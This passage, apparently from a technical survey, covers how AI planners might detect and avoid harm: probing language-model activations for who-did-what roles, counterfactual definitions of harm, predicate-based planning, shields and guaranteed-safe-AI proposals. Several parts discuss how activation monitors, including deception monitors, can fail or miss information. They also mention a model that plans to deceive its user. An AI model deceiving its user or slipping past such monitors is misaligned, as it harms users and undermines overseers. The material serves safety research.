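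An earlier method, from *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), tests complete statements. In one task, a language model reads about beakers whose contents change. The method turns each possible description of a beaker's contents into a vector and compares it with the activations at the words that first described the beaker. It then selects the description that fits best. This is practical when there are few possible statements, but 50 workers and 20 vehicles give 1,000 possible statements about who drives what. Propositional probes would need to recognise only the 70 items and match them.

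A monitor that reads only the last token before an agent acts could miss much of the information about who does what to whom. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on texts about objects moving between boxes, and found that its activations at the final token do not store the contents of all the boxes.

### Relations stored apart from names

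In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) asked whether a model stores a relation as a fact about a named individual. They gave models texts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a second text, in which Eve's mother is Daisy. The model named Alice as Eve's mother, whereas it would have named Daisy if the activations for "Eve" had contained the fact "has mother Daisy". It also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, although the second half of the text still named Beth as Carol's mother.

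The activations therefore seem to combine a name with a place in the family, in this case the middle generation:

$$a(n, s) \approx \phi_{\text{name}}(n) + \phi_{\text{place}}(s).$$

If this is right, subtracting the activation for a name in one place from the activation for the same name in another should cancel the name. Qin and colleagues did this, then added the resulting vector to the activation for one person in a new text and subtracted it from the activation for another. The model answered as if the two people had changed places. The result held in most of the 14 settings they tested, which included ages and biological interactions but not injuries, and in most of the models that could do the tasks.

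The models mostly stored the stated relations separately and combined them only when a question required it, although some answers about family trees didn't fit this pattern. A text may say that a forklift hits a rack and that the rack falls on Ana. If the model stores only those two links, a monitor that searches its activations for "the forklift injures Ana" could find nothing until a question makes the model combine them.

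Qin and colleagues also found that a model uses different parts of its memory to answer a question and its inverse. By editing one part, they produced a model that still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother. They planted this contradiction, so it doesn't show that such contradictions arise in ordinary use. But a model's answers to "Whom does this plan injure?" and "What injures Ana?" may still be inconsistent, so designers of a planner that relies on them should test both questions.

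### Roles in the verbalizable workspace

The J-lens gives a list of words for each activation. It reads a part of the activation called the J-space, and its developers did not determine whether the J-space records roles. Dawlah and colleagues tested this on three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT was trained to follow instructions. They wrote sets of four sentences that vary a person's role and position in the sentence independently, and followed each sentence with a question about who did the action. In the example below, the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer", so it is positive when the model gives "doctor" the higher probability.

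| Sentence | Doctor's role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Agent | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Agent | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Patient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Patient | −2.38 |

The main test used 2,400 sentences per model about three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger. Dawlah and colleagues trained linear probes to identify a person's role from the activation at the end of the sentence. They gave each probe the full activation, the J-space part (the 16 most active lens directions), the rest of the activation, or a random 16-dimensional subspace. The figures are percentages, and guessing would give 50%.

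| Source | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Everything outside the J-space part | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random subspace | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| J-space part | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The J-space part gave less information about roles than a random subspace of the same size, even with nonlinear probes. In one model, its most active words included "sentence", "noun" and "Passive", which describe the grammar rather than who did what.

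The high scores apply only to pairs of people in the probe's training data. When the researchers trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, accuracy with the full activation was only 28% at the end of the sentence. They attribute this below-chance result to the design of the test. A tensor product would also make it hard for a probe to transfer. Reversing the roles of the doctor and the nurse changes the representation by

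$$(f_{\text{doctor}} - f_{\text{nurse}}) \otimes (r_{\text{agent}} - r_{\text{patient}}),$$

which depends on the two people as well as the roles. A direction learned from this pair might therefore be useless for a driver and a passenger. At the token for the person, the full activation did transfer, with an accuracy of 59% to 64%, while the J-space part stayed at 51% to 52%.

The second experiment steered the models along a direction fitted to their answers about roles. In Gemma-3-12B, steering towards "agent" raised the score by 0.94, which multiplies the odds of naming that person by about 2.6, and steering the other way lowered it by 0.99. But steering can change the answer without changing which role the model has assigned. In the doctor example, the average score is 8.56 when the doctor is the agent and −1.69 when he is the patient, a gap of 10.25. The gap should shrink if steering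 changes the assigned roles, but it stays the same if steering adds 0.94 to both scores, which makes the model more likely to say "doctor" after any sentence.

In all three models, steering changed the gap no more than a control that steered along the direction for someone not in the sentence. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that the direction affects what a model reports about roles but not how it assigns them. The evidence is weak because Qwen didn't show the two-way effect on reports, and a separate check that swapped one person's identity for another's had almost no effect in any model. The interventions may have been too weak to affect binding. The procedure also fits the direction to the full activation rather than only to the J-space.

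The third experiment removed the ten most active lens directions from the activation for the person. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%. The model still correctly answered 92% of questions about which person matched a professional description, so the removal did not just erase information about who was in the sentence. Removing random directions barely lowered accuracy, and the result held for two other versions of the lens. In Qwen, accuracy on roles fell only from 79.0% to 76.8%.

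The results for Gemma-3-12B are harder to interpret. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74%, but its performance on the comparison questions also fell, and the two tasks failed a check for equal difficulty. Dawlah and colleagues count this as no specific damage to binding, but the failed check leaves the question open for this model. The J-space therefore contributes to role binding in at least one model, even though a probe can't read the roles from it.

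### Planning with a list of concepts

Suppose a planner subtracts one point per second and 10,000 points whenever a readout lists "robot", "human" and "harm" together. In one plan, the robot stops, a worker damages its wheel while getting past, and the task takes 70 seconds. In the other, the robot runs into the worker and the task takes 40 seconds. The readout lists all three concepts for both plans, so they score −10,070 and −10,040, and the planner chooses the one that hits the worker. If the penalty applied only when the human was the one harmed, the scores would be −70 and −10,040, and the planner would stop the robot. Dawlah and colleagues give a similar example for deception monitors, where a list of concepts cannot distinguish a model that plans to deceive its user from a user who plans to deceive the model.

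Such a list can still be useful for initial screening. If a warehouse's plans rarely involve robots, people and harm together, the operator can send every plan that does to a slower check that recovers the roles. Propositional probes might serve as that check. A readout could also find the part of the activation that represents the worker and then read her role there, but the 59% to 64% accuracy on new pairs of people is far too low for this use. These experiments used text, so they don't show how a world model trained on camera images would represent the same roles.

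A planner can't tell from roles alone whether anyone comes to harm, even if the roles are correct. In "the foreman sent Ana into aisle 7", the foreman is the agent and Ana is the patient. Whether he harmed her depends on what happened to her there and what would have happened if he had not sent her.

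## Defining harm as a causal relation

Suppose Ana leaves aisle 7 with a broken arm. A forklift may have hit her, or a colleague may have broken her arm while pulling her out from under a falling rack. Her condition is the same in both cases, but she would have been unhurt without the forklift and might have died without the colleague. Harm is therefore a relation between an action, a person and what would otherwise have happened, rather than a property of the person's final state.

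The most widely held version of this idea is the counterfactual comparative account. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) describes it roughly as the view that an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off in the closest possible world where it did not occur. A planner that applies this account needs a way to work out what would happen in that world.

### Counterfactuals in a causal model

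A structural causal model provides one. It consists of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, and background factors that the model leaves unexplained. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use such a model to compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Three independent background factors determine what happens to each patient:

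- 50% of patients are robust and survive without treatment.
- 40% are resistant to treatment 1, which has no effect on them. It cures everyone else.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them. It cures everyone else.

Suppose a patient dies after treatment 2. To find out what would have happened without it, we first infer from the treatment and her death that she was allergic and that there is a 50% chance she was robust. We then change the treatment to "none", keep these background factors the same and recompute the outcome. The chance that she would have survived is 50%. A patient who dies after treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so she would have died anyway.

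| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Survive in total | 80 | 80 |

Both treatments save 80% of patients, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1 for this reason.

### A formula for harm

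Their definition measures how much better off the person would have been under a default action $\bar a$:

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $a$ is the action taken, $x$ the context, $y$ the outcome and $U$ the person's utility. $Y_{\bar a}$ is the outcome the default action would have produced. The maximum excludes cases where the default would have been worse for the person. Those cases count as benefit, which has the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

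If survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default is no treatment, each death after treatment 2 involves a harm of 0.5. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1, because 20% of the patients who receive it die, and treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero.

Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm equals its gain in expected utility over the default. This gain is $0.3 - 0$ for treatment 1 and $0.4 - 0.1$ for treatment 2, so an agent that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. A harm-averse agent instead maximises the expected value of

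$$V = U - \lambda h,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much extra the harm counts. With $\lambda = 1$, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Treatment 2 would have to save more than 86.7% of patients to overtake it.

Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested \$80 and expects a return of \$100, with a standard deviation of \$100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds \$10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her \$80. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses the certain \$10, whatever the size of the penalty. The trade doesn't change the variance, so the assistant can always do better by changing the size of the investment or cancelling it. A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. It makes the trade if $\lambda$ is above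 about 12, and otherwise multiplies the investment by 20.

### Choosing the default action

The amount of harm depends on the default action. Suppose a doctor gives a patient no treatment when clinical guidelines require treatment 1. With treatment 1 as the default, the expected harm is 0.3, because 30% of patients die untreated but would have survived with treatment 1. If a bystander with no duty to the patient does nothing, the natural default is no treatment, and the harm is zero.

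Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing the default. They regard the choice as part of the question, just as a researcher who measures a drug's effect has to choose what to compare it with. If a planner's default is the forklift's usual route down aisle 7, taking that route never counts as harm, even if it injures someone, because the route is being compared with itself.

### Objectives without counterfactuals

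Penalising bad outcomes more heavily after some actions than after others, such as scoring a death after treatment 2 lower than a death after treatment 1, does not guarantee that an agent avoids needless harm. Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if its score $J(a,x,y)$ depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. They call an action needlessly harmful if another offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. They prove that for every factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make a needlessly harmful action optimal. Retraining the agent after the change doesn't prevent this. The theorem assumes that, among the default action and two others, none is better than another regardless of the outcome.

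The idea behind the proof is that two populations can have the same survival rates but different amounts of harm. Suppose a hypothetical treatment 3 saves 80% of patients, as treatment 2 does, and harms 10% in either population. In one population, everyone allergic to treatment 2 would have died untreated, so treatment 2 harms nobody. In the other, they would all have survived untreated, so it harms 20%. A factual objective gives each treatment the same score in both populations. Ranking either treatment higher therefore favors the more harmful one in one of the populations, and a tie permits the more harmful choice in both.

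The theorem shows that such a change exists for every factual objective, but not that it is likely. The theorem also matters only to someone who accepts this definition of harm.

Richens and colleagues also tested how much avoiding harm would reduce the benefit of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. They counted a patient as harmed only if their symptoms ended up worse than they would have been at the default dose of zero, which excludes side effects. The dose with the greatest expected improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day, and setting $\lambda$ to 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Lower doses could halve the expected harm for 0.2% less improvement, or cut it by 90% for 2% less. The figures assume that the same random factors affect a patient at every dose, which trial data can't confirm.

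### Actual causation and a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default utility instead of a default action, and a broader test of causation. An action $a$ rather than $a'$ caused an outcome $o$ rather than $o'$ if $a$ and $o$ both happened, and switching to $a'$ would have produced $o'$ while some set of other variables, possibly empty, kept the values they actually had. The action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

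1. Her utility in $o$ is below the default utility $d$.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused $o$ rather than an outcome that is better for her.

It strictly harms her if, in addition, that alternative would not have left her even worse off.

Holding variables fixed solves the problem of pre-emption, in which one cause of an injury forestalls another. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so a simple counterfactual comparison implies that it did him no harm. Beckers and colleagues add a variable for whether the cannonball kills him, and its value is "no" because he is already dead. If we hold it at "no" and remove the heart attack, he survives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him.

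Their third condition matters for machines that choose between injuries. Suppose a self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Bob, who is in the driver's seat, would need 10 seconds to take over, so the self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the self-driving car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob claims that he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes this option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the dispute is about which options were available, but it doesn't resolve it.

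The default utility separates harm from failure to benefit. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but nobody owed them to him, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no clubs and find no harm. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where the waiter can expect one, but not in much of Europe. Their numerical version of the definition, in *Quantifying Harm* (2022), measures harm by how far the person falls below the default or the best available alternative, whichever is lower. If a tip of \$20 is customary but a customer can give at most \$5, leaving \$1 does \$4 of harm.

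### Where the definitions disagree

Richens and colleagues can also handle pre-emption by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. The basic formula gives no harm, because Bob would have lost the clubs anyway, but if we hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed, the result is that Alice harmed Bob directly. Beckers and colleagues object that without a rule for choosing paths, a modeller can tailor the result.

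Richens and colleagues reply that no single formula could suit every case. Suppose Alice steals \$1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing \$2. Now suppose Alice shoots Bob to spare him from being tortured to death by Eve. The two cases have the same causal structure, but many people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. The last three cases in the table below are counterexamples that Richens and colleagues raise against the rival definition.

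| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alice steals Bob's clubs just before Eve would have | Harm on the direct path only | Harm |
| Alice keeps her own clubs, which Bob had no claim to | No harm | No harm |
| Alice keeps her clubs, and Eve robs Bob because he has no club in his hand | No harm | Harm |
| An officer doesn't try to save a drowning soldier, and a sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him during a rescue | No harm | Harm |
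| Alice steals \$100 from Bob, and Eve then gives him \$100 | \$100 of harm on the direct path | No harm, if the default is what Bob had at the start |

In the soldier case, the causation test lets us hold fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having caused the death. A defender of the definition could dispute the choice of variables or defaults in these cases.

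Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off. If the standard medicine is the default action, the formula of Richens and colleagues gives no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the default is only a basis for comparison, and that here we should compare with no treatment.

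The range of alternatives can also change the result. Suppose doctors can use either treatment from the earlier example, and the default utility is that of survival. Of the 20% of patients who die on treatment 1, four in five would have survived on treatment 2, so the definition of Beckers and colleagues implies that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients. The same calculation gives 16% for treatment 2, so the two treatments no longer differ. If the only alternative is no treatment, the figures are again 0% for treatment 1 and 10% for treatment 2.

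### Objections to comparative accounts

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (Klocksiem 2012) lists five standard objections to the account. Two are pre-emption and failure to benefit, and a third is that the account finds many harms where there is only one. The fourth, the non-identity problem, concerns acts that affect who will be born. If such an act causes someone to be born into misery, she would not have existed without it, so it is hard to say that she would have been better off. The fifth is that the account has trouble explaining how someone can harm a person while benefiting her. Seana Shiffrin, for example, holds that a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm does harm her. Beckers and colleagues reply that whether the rescuer harms her depends on whether she could have been rescued without the fracture, and on whether the default is to be unhurt or merely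 alive.

Other accounts of harm do not compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Rabenberg writes in *Harm* that Shiffrin regards harm as a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. A historical account compares a person's condition with her earlier one. A planner could apply either account using only predicted states, but both would count Ana's broken arm as a harm even when breaking it was necessary to save her life. Richens and colleagues object to accounts that require an intrinsically bad condition, because someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner even though the winner is still rich.

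Some philosophers keep the comparison but change what they compare with. Immerman defends one such version in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* and argues that it solves the pre-emption problem. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* restricts the comparison to alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. Others doubt that any such revision works.

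Giving harm extra weight can also lead an agent to choose the option more likely to kill. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil imagine someone who has to play with one of two guns, each holding one bullet, one with six chambers and the other with seven. If the six-chamber gun is the default and the results of the two guns are independent, switching to the seven-chamber gun has probability $\frac16 \times \frac67 = \frac{6}{42}$ of saving a player who would have died and probability $\frac17 \times \frac56 = \frac{5}{42}$ of killing one who would have lived. A harm-averse agent therefore keeps the six-chamber gun if $\lambda$ is above 0.2.

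One of their remedies treats each player's outcome as a probability instead of a fixed fact that the spin reveals. The seven-chamber gun then gives everyone a better chance of survival, so switching harms nobody. Treatment 2 is still harmful, as long as robustness is a fixed trait, because it lowers a robust patient's chance of survival from 100% to 80%. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) likewise develops a theory of counterfactuals that doesn't assume a deterministic world.

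*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) defends the extra weight by applying the same numbers to bail. Suppose 6/7 of arrestees would avoid rearrest under cash bail and 5/6 if released. Choosing release no longer seems absurd, even though it leads to slightly more rearrests. The paper concludes that whether the extra weight makes sense depends on the decision.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that counting how many people are worse off can rank three options in a circle. In their invented tuberculosis trials, at least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than untreated, at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, and at least two-thirds do better untreated than on weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud recommend ranking treatments by expected utility, which cannot produce a circle but would again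 make treatments 1 and 2 equal. The objective of Richens and colleagues avoids the circle because it also depends on how much each person gains or loses. With a positive $\lambda$, an option scores higher than the default only if it has higher expected utility.

### What a world model has to provide

Both definitions require a variable for the person's welfare. De Villiers-Botha (2018) argues in *Harm* that the counterfactual account only appears to be neutral about what well-being is. The designer therefore has to choose a measure of well-being. A harm direction in a language model can serve as that measure only if it tracks how the person fares under each action.

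The designer also has to supply a default, since predictions of what happens don't establish what a person is entitled to expect. Richens and colleagues need a default action and sometimes a set of causal paths. Beckers and colleagues need a default utility and a list of the available actions. Their test can also take too much computation to be practical in large models, because it may have to check every alternative and every set of variables to hold fixed, though they expect models for questions of harm to be small. Richens and colleagues point out that even their dose model has a continuous range of actions, so the test cannot check them all.

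The hardest requirement is to predict what would happen to the same person under two different actions. The world models described earlier predict the outcomes of each action separately. For the treatments, such a model could learn that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment, but not which patients they are. Even a perfect randomised trial has this limitation, as Sawant and Stensrud stress. It only places bounds on the probability of harm:

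$$\max\{0,\,P(Y_{\bar a}=1)-P(Y_a=1)\} \;\le\; P(Y_{\bar a}=1,\,Y_a=0) \;\le\; \min\{P(Y_{\bar a}=1),\,P(Y_a=0)\}.$$

The bounds are 0 and 20% for both treatments. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the causal model is unknown. This guarantees at least the intended degree of caution, but it gives the two treatments the same score. Telling them apart requires evidence about how they work, for example that treatment 1 cannot kill anyone.

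The problem is smaller if the default is certain to be safe. On the detour from aisle 7, the worker is certain to be unhurt. If the risk of injury in aisle 7 is 1%, both bounds are also 1%, so ordinary predictions are enough.

In other settings, researchers rely on assumptions. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies systems that help experts classify things, where harm can occur only if the expert would have been right without help. Under certain assumptions, its method estimates or bounds the average harm from data and finds settings that keep it below a chosen limit. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures, at each step of a sequence of decisions, the share of people who do worse under an action that is better on average. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm relative to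 an AI system's internal model, so an agent that avoids harm in this sense can still injure someone if its model is wrong.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) has designers describe a harmful event in natural language instead of giving a general mathematical definition of harm. A guardrail withholds any prediction that would raise the log-odds of that event by at least a set threshold, compared with giving no prediction. This approach still needs a default for the comparison, which is to abstain.

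## Learned predicates that a planner can search over

The previous section defined harm as a relation between an action and a person. A planner can test for this relation if the designer supplies it as a predicate such as Harms(action, person), which is true or false once a specific action and person are filled in. Symbolic planners work entirely with predicates.

### Searching over sets of true statements

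*Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a planner works. Each predicate has a classifier, a function that takes a detailed state and returns true or false. Filling in In(person, place) with a particular person and place gives a ground atom, such as In(Ana, aisle 7). The planner describes a state by the set $s$ of ground atoms that are true in it.

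An action has preconditions, add effects and delete effects, all of which are sets of atoms. The planner may use the action only if $s$ contains every precondition. The next state is then

$$s' = (s \setminus \text{Eff}^-) \cup \text{Eff}^+,$$

which removes the delete effects and inserts the add effects.

In the warehouse, suppose the starting state is {At(forklift, depot), In(Ana, aisle 7)} and the goal is At(forklift, bay). The agent has three actions, with invented durations:

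| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive down aisle 7 | At(forklift, depot) | At(forklift, bay) | At(forklift, depot) | 40 |
| Take the detour | At(forklift, depot) | At(forklift, bay) | At(forklift, depot) | 70 |
| Call Ana out | In(Ana, aisle 7) | In(Ana, office) | In(Ana, aisle 7) | 15 |

The designer adds a constraint that no step may make Harms(action, person) true, and defines driving down an aisle as harming anyone in it. The planner would otherwise send the forklift down aisle 7, but the constraint rules out that step at the start, while Ana is in the aisle. The detour takes 70 seconds. Calling Ana out first makes aisle 7 permissible, and that plan takes only 55 seconds. Silver and colleagues find such plans with A* search, which always extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost remaining.

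With a constraint, the planner rejects any plan that harms somebody, however much time it would save, whereas with a penalty that is too small, it may accept the harm to save time. But someone has to decide whether a 1% risk of injury makes Harms true. If every available plan harms somebody, the planner finds no plan, even if one would do far less damage than the others. The definition of Harms in this example is also crude because it doesn't compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened.

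Missing information is a more serious problem. An atom that is absent from $s$ counts as false, so if no camera shows Ana, the planner treats aisle 7 as empty. A safer design makes Clear(aisle 7) a precondition for driving there, so the forklift must establish that the aisle is empty before entering.

The list of actions also omits speeds and exact paths, so Silver and colleagues plan on two levels. After the search finds an abstract plan, a neural network called a sampler proposes the continuous details of each action. The planner simulates the action and checks that it produces the expected set of atoms. If it doesn't, the planner tries other details, and eventually another abstract plan. This check covers only the state at the end of each action, so if a forklift clips Ana on the way, the planner rejects the motion only when a predicate such as Injured(Ana) records the result.

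### Learning predicates from skills and demonstrations

Engineers usually write predicates by hand. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes a method for deriving them from an agent's skills, which Konidaris and two colleagues had developed a year earlier. To plan with a skill, an agent needs to know which states the skill can start in and which states it ends in. Symbols for those sets of states are enough for planning, so the skills determine the right symbols, and adding a skill requires a new set of symbols. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) does the reverse, starting from given symbols and learning skills that make them true.

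This result gives designers little reason to expect a symbol for harm to emerge by itself. If a forklift can drive, lift and unload equally well whether or not Ana is injured, none of its skills requires a symbol for injury. A first-aid skill would require one, because an agent can give first aid only when someone is hurt.

Silver and colleagues learn predicates from 50 to 200 demonstrations. Their system starts with the predicates that express the goal, such as On(block, block), and searches a formal grammar for more, keeping those that most reduce estimated planning time. In a block-stacking task, it found four predicates that correspond to a block being held, a block not being held, the hand being empty and nothing being on top of a block. Choosing predicates this way worked much better than choosing them by how well they predict the next state, but it also favours predicates that help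 the robot finish its task. Near-optimal demonstrations of deliveries contain no injuries, so a predicate for injury would not shorten planning.

Learned predicates also lack descriptive names. In *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025), the action of dropping an object requires two predicates called P2_1 and P2_2, and a reader has to work out what they mean from the actions that make them true. An operator would have to do the same to find out whether any learned predicate covers people.

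### Predicates judged by a vision-language model

Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input, can supply predicates with readable names. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes pix2pred, a system that uses them this way for Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. It takes a few demonstrations, recorded as images from a person's point of view, along with the names of the objects, the robot's skills and a few predicates for stating goals. It used six demonstrations for Cleanup, a task that involves clearing and wiping a table, and ten for operating a juicer.

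1. A VLM receives the images and actions from each demonstration and proposes ground atoms. The program deletes any that mention unknown objects and replaces the remaining names with variables, so that an atom about one table becomes a predicate about tables.
2. The VLM labels every proposed predicate as true, false or unknown in every state. The program counts "unknown" as false.
3. Starting with an empty set, the program repeatedly adds the predicate that most improves an estimate of planning efficiency, and learns preconditions and effects for the actions each time. It stops when the improvement becomes small.
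4. In a new room, the VLM labels the current state with the selected predicates, and a standard planner searches for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

The output is a small symbolic world model. For Cleanup, it included predicates for being an eraser and being on the floor. Selecting among the proposed predicates is essential, because the VLM often proposed over 100, and a version that kept them all failed completely in the simulated tests.

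In tests with new objects, rooms and goals, pix2pred produced a correct plan in 15 of 15 Cleanup trials and 10 of 15 juicer trials. A VLM that wrote plans directly, with the same demonstrations in its prompt, did so in 11 and 5, respectively. All of pix2pred's failures in the real-world tests came from the VLM misjudging a predicate. The VLM was Gemini 2.0 Flash, so current models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

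Even with a newer model, the method assumes that someone lists the relevant objects for each task and that the robot can see all of them. If Ana, the worker, isn't on the list, the planner has no atoms about her. If she is on the list but hidden behind pallets, the VLM may label In(Ana, aisle 7) "unknown", which the program turns into "false".

The demonstrations also contain only successful actions, so they give no examples of harm. *VisualPredicator* (2024) describes a robot that collects its own experience and can define new predicates in terms of existing ones. A designer could define Harms this way, from simpler predicates such as whether a person is in the forklift's path, and test each one separately.

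### How classification errors accumulate

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and a predicate classifier is right 99% of the time at each. If the errors are independent, the probability that it is right at every step is

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

If each step depends on five such predicates, the plan depends on 100 judgements, and the probability that all of them are right falls to 37%. The classifier would have to be about 99.95% accurate on each judgement to get all 20 right 99% of the time.

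Real errors are rarely independent. If a stack of pallets blocks a camera's view of Ana, the camera misses her in every frame, so checking 20 frames may be no better than checking one. Average accuracy also doesn't distinguish false alarms, which waste time, from missed people. If a forklift meets one person on each of 100 deliveries a day, and its classifier independently misses 1% of people, it has a 63% chance of missing at least one person each day. In some of their tests, Athalye and colleagues had the robot replan after each action, which can correct a mistake about an eraser but can't undo an injury.

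### Shields and concept bottlenecks

Designers can also enforce a constraint on an agent that learns by trial and error. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduces a component called a shield, which either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. As *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) formalises it, a shield $S(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. An agent with policy $\pi$ then acts according to

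$$\pi^S(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,S(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s)\,S(s,a')}.$$

Suppose the agent would take aisle 7 with probability 0.6, take the detour with probability 0.3 and wait with probability 0.1. If the shield blocks aisle 7, these probabilities become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. If it blocks every action, the agent follows a default policy, which in a warehouse might be to brake.

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield that calculates the probability of a violation in the near future for each action. It blocks any action whose probability is too high relative to that of the safest action. The agent therefore always has an action available, though it may be dangerous. If the limit were ten times the lowest risk, the shield would block going through aisle 7 at a 1% risk when the detour's risk was 0.01%, but allow it when the detour's risk was 0.5%.

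All these calculations require a model in which someone has already marked the bad states. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates its model automatically from a grid world whose program labels the squares that contain lava. A warehouse has no such labels, so the shield would depend on a learned predicate for injury and would fail to block actions that lead to injuries the predicate misses.

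A basic shield only filters actions, though *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* also tests "informed" shields, which update the agent's value function by penalising blocked actions. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, could instead restrict the information that the value function receives. One network predicts a short list of named concepts from the input, and a second computes the output from that list alone:

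$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c).$$

In one of their examples, a model graded arthritis from knee X-rays by first predicting concepts such as bone spurs, and a doctor could correct a concept and get a new grade. An operator could similarly set "person in path" to 1 in a forklift's value function and check that the plan's score falls. The designer needs labelled examples of every concept, and a harm that isn't on the list of concepts can't affect the score. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) found that concept values can carry unrelated information when they are probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. The number labelled "person in path" might then carry information about something other than people, and the value function might respond to it.

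### Guaranteed safe AI and the specification of harm

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more ambitious use of explicit models. It counts a system as guaranteed safe if the system comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states the property the system should have, and a verifier shows that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. For the forklift, the specification might limit the probability of injuring anyone to one in a million per delivery.

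The world model should cover every possible effect relevant to the specification, though it can omit other details. Where feasible, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few. A model built this way would treat an unobserved aisle as possibly occupied. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the verifier proves a risk limit of one in a million but the model's probabilities can be wrong by one in a thousand, the real limit is just over one in a thousand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned world models that people can formally verify, and cites work on models whose abstraction error they can measure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that accurate prediction doesn't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or control can also lead to unsafe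 decisions.

Researchers disagree about whether anyone can write the specification. Engineers already specify limits on a robot's speed, force and distance from people. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that such constraints cover only the hazards that someone has expressed in advance as conditions on the state. For example, a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in water.

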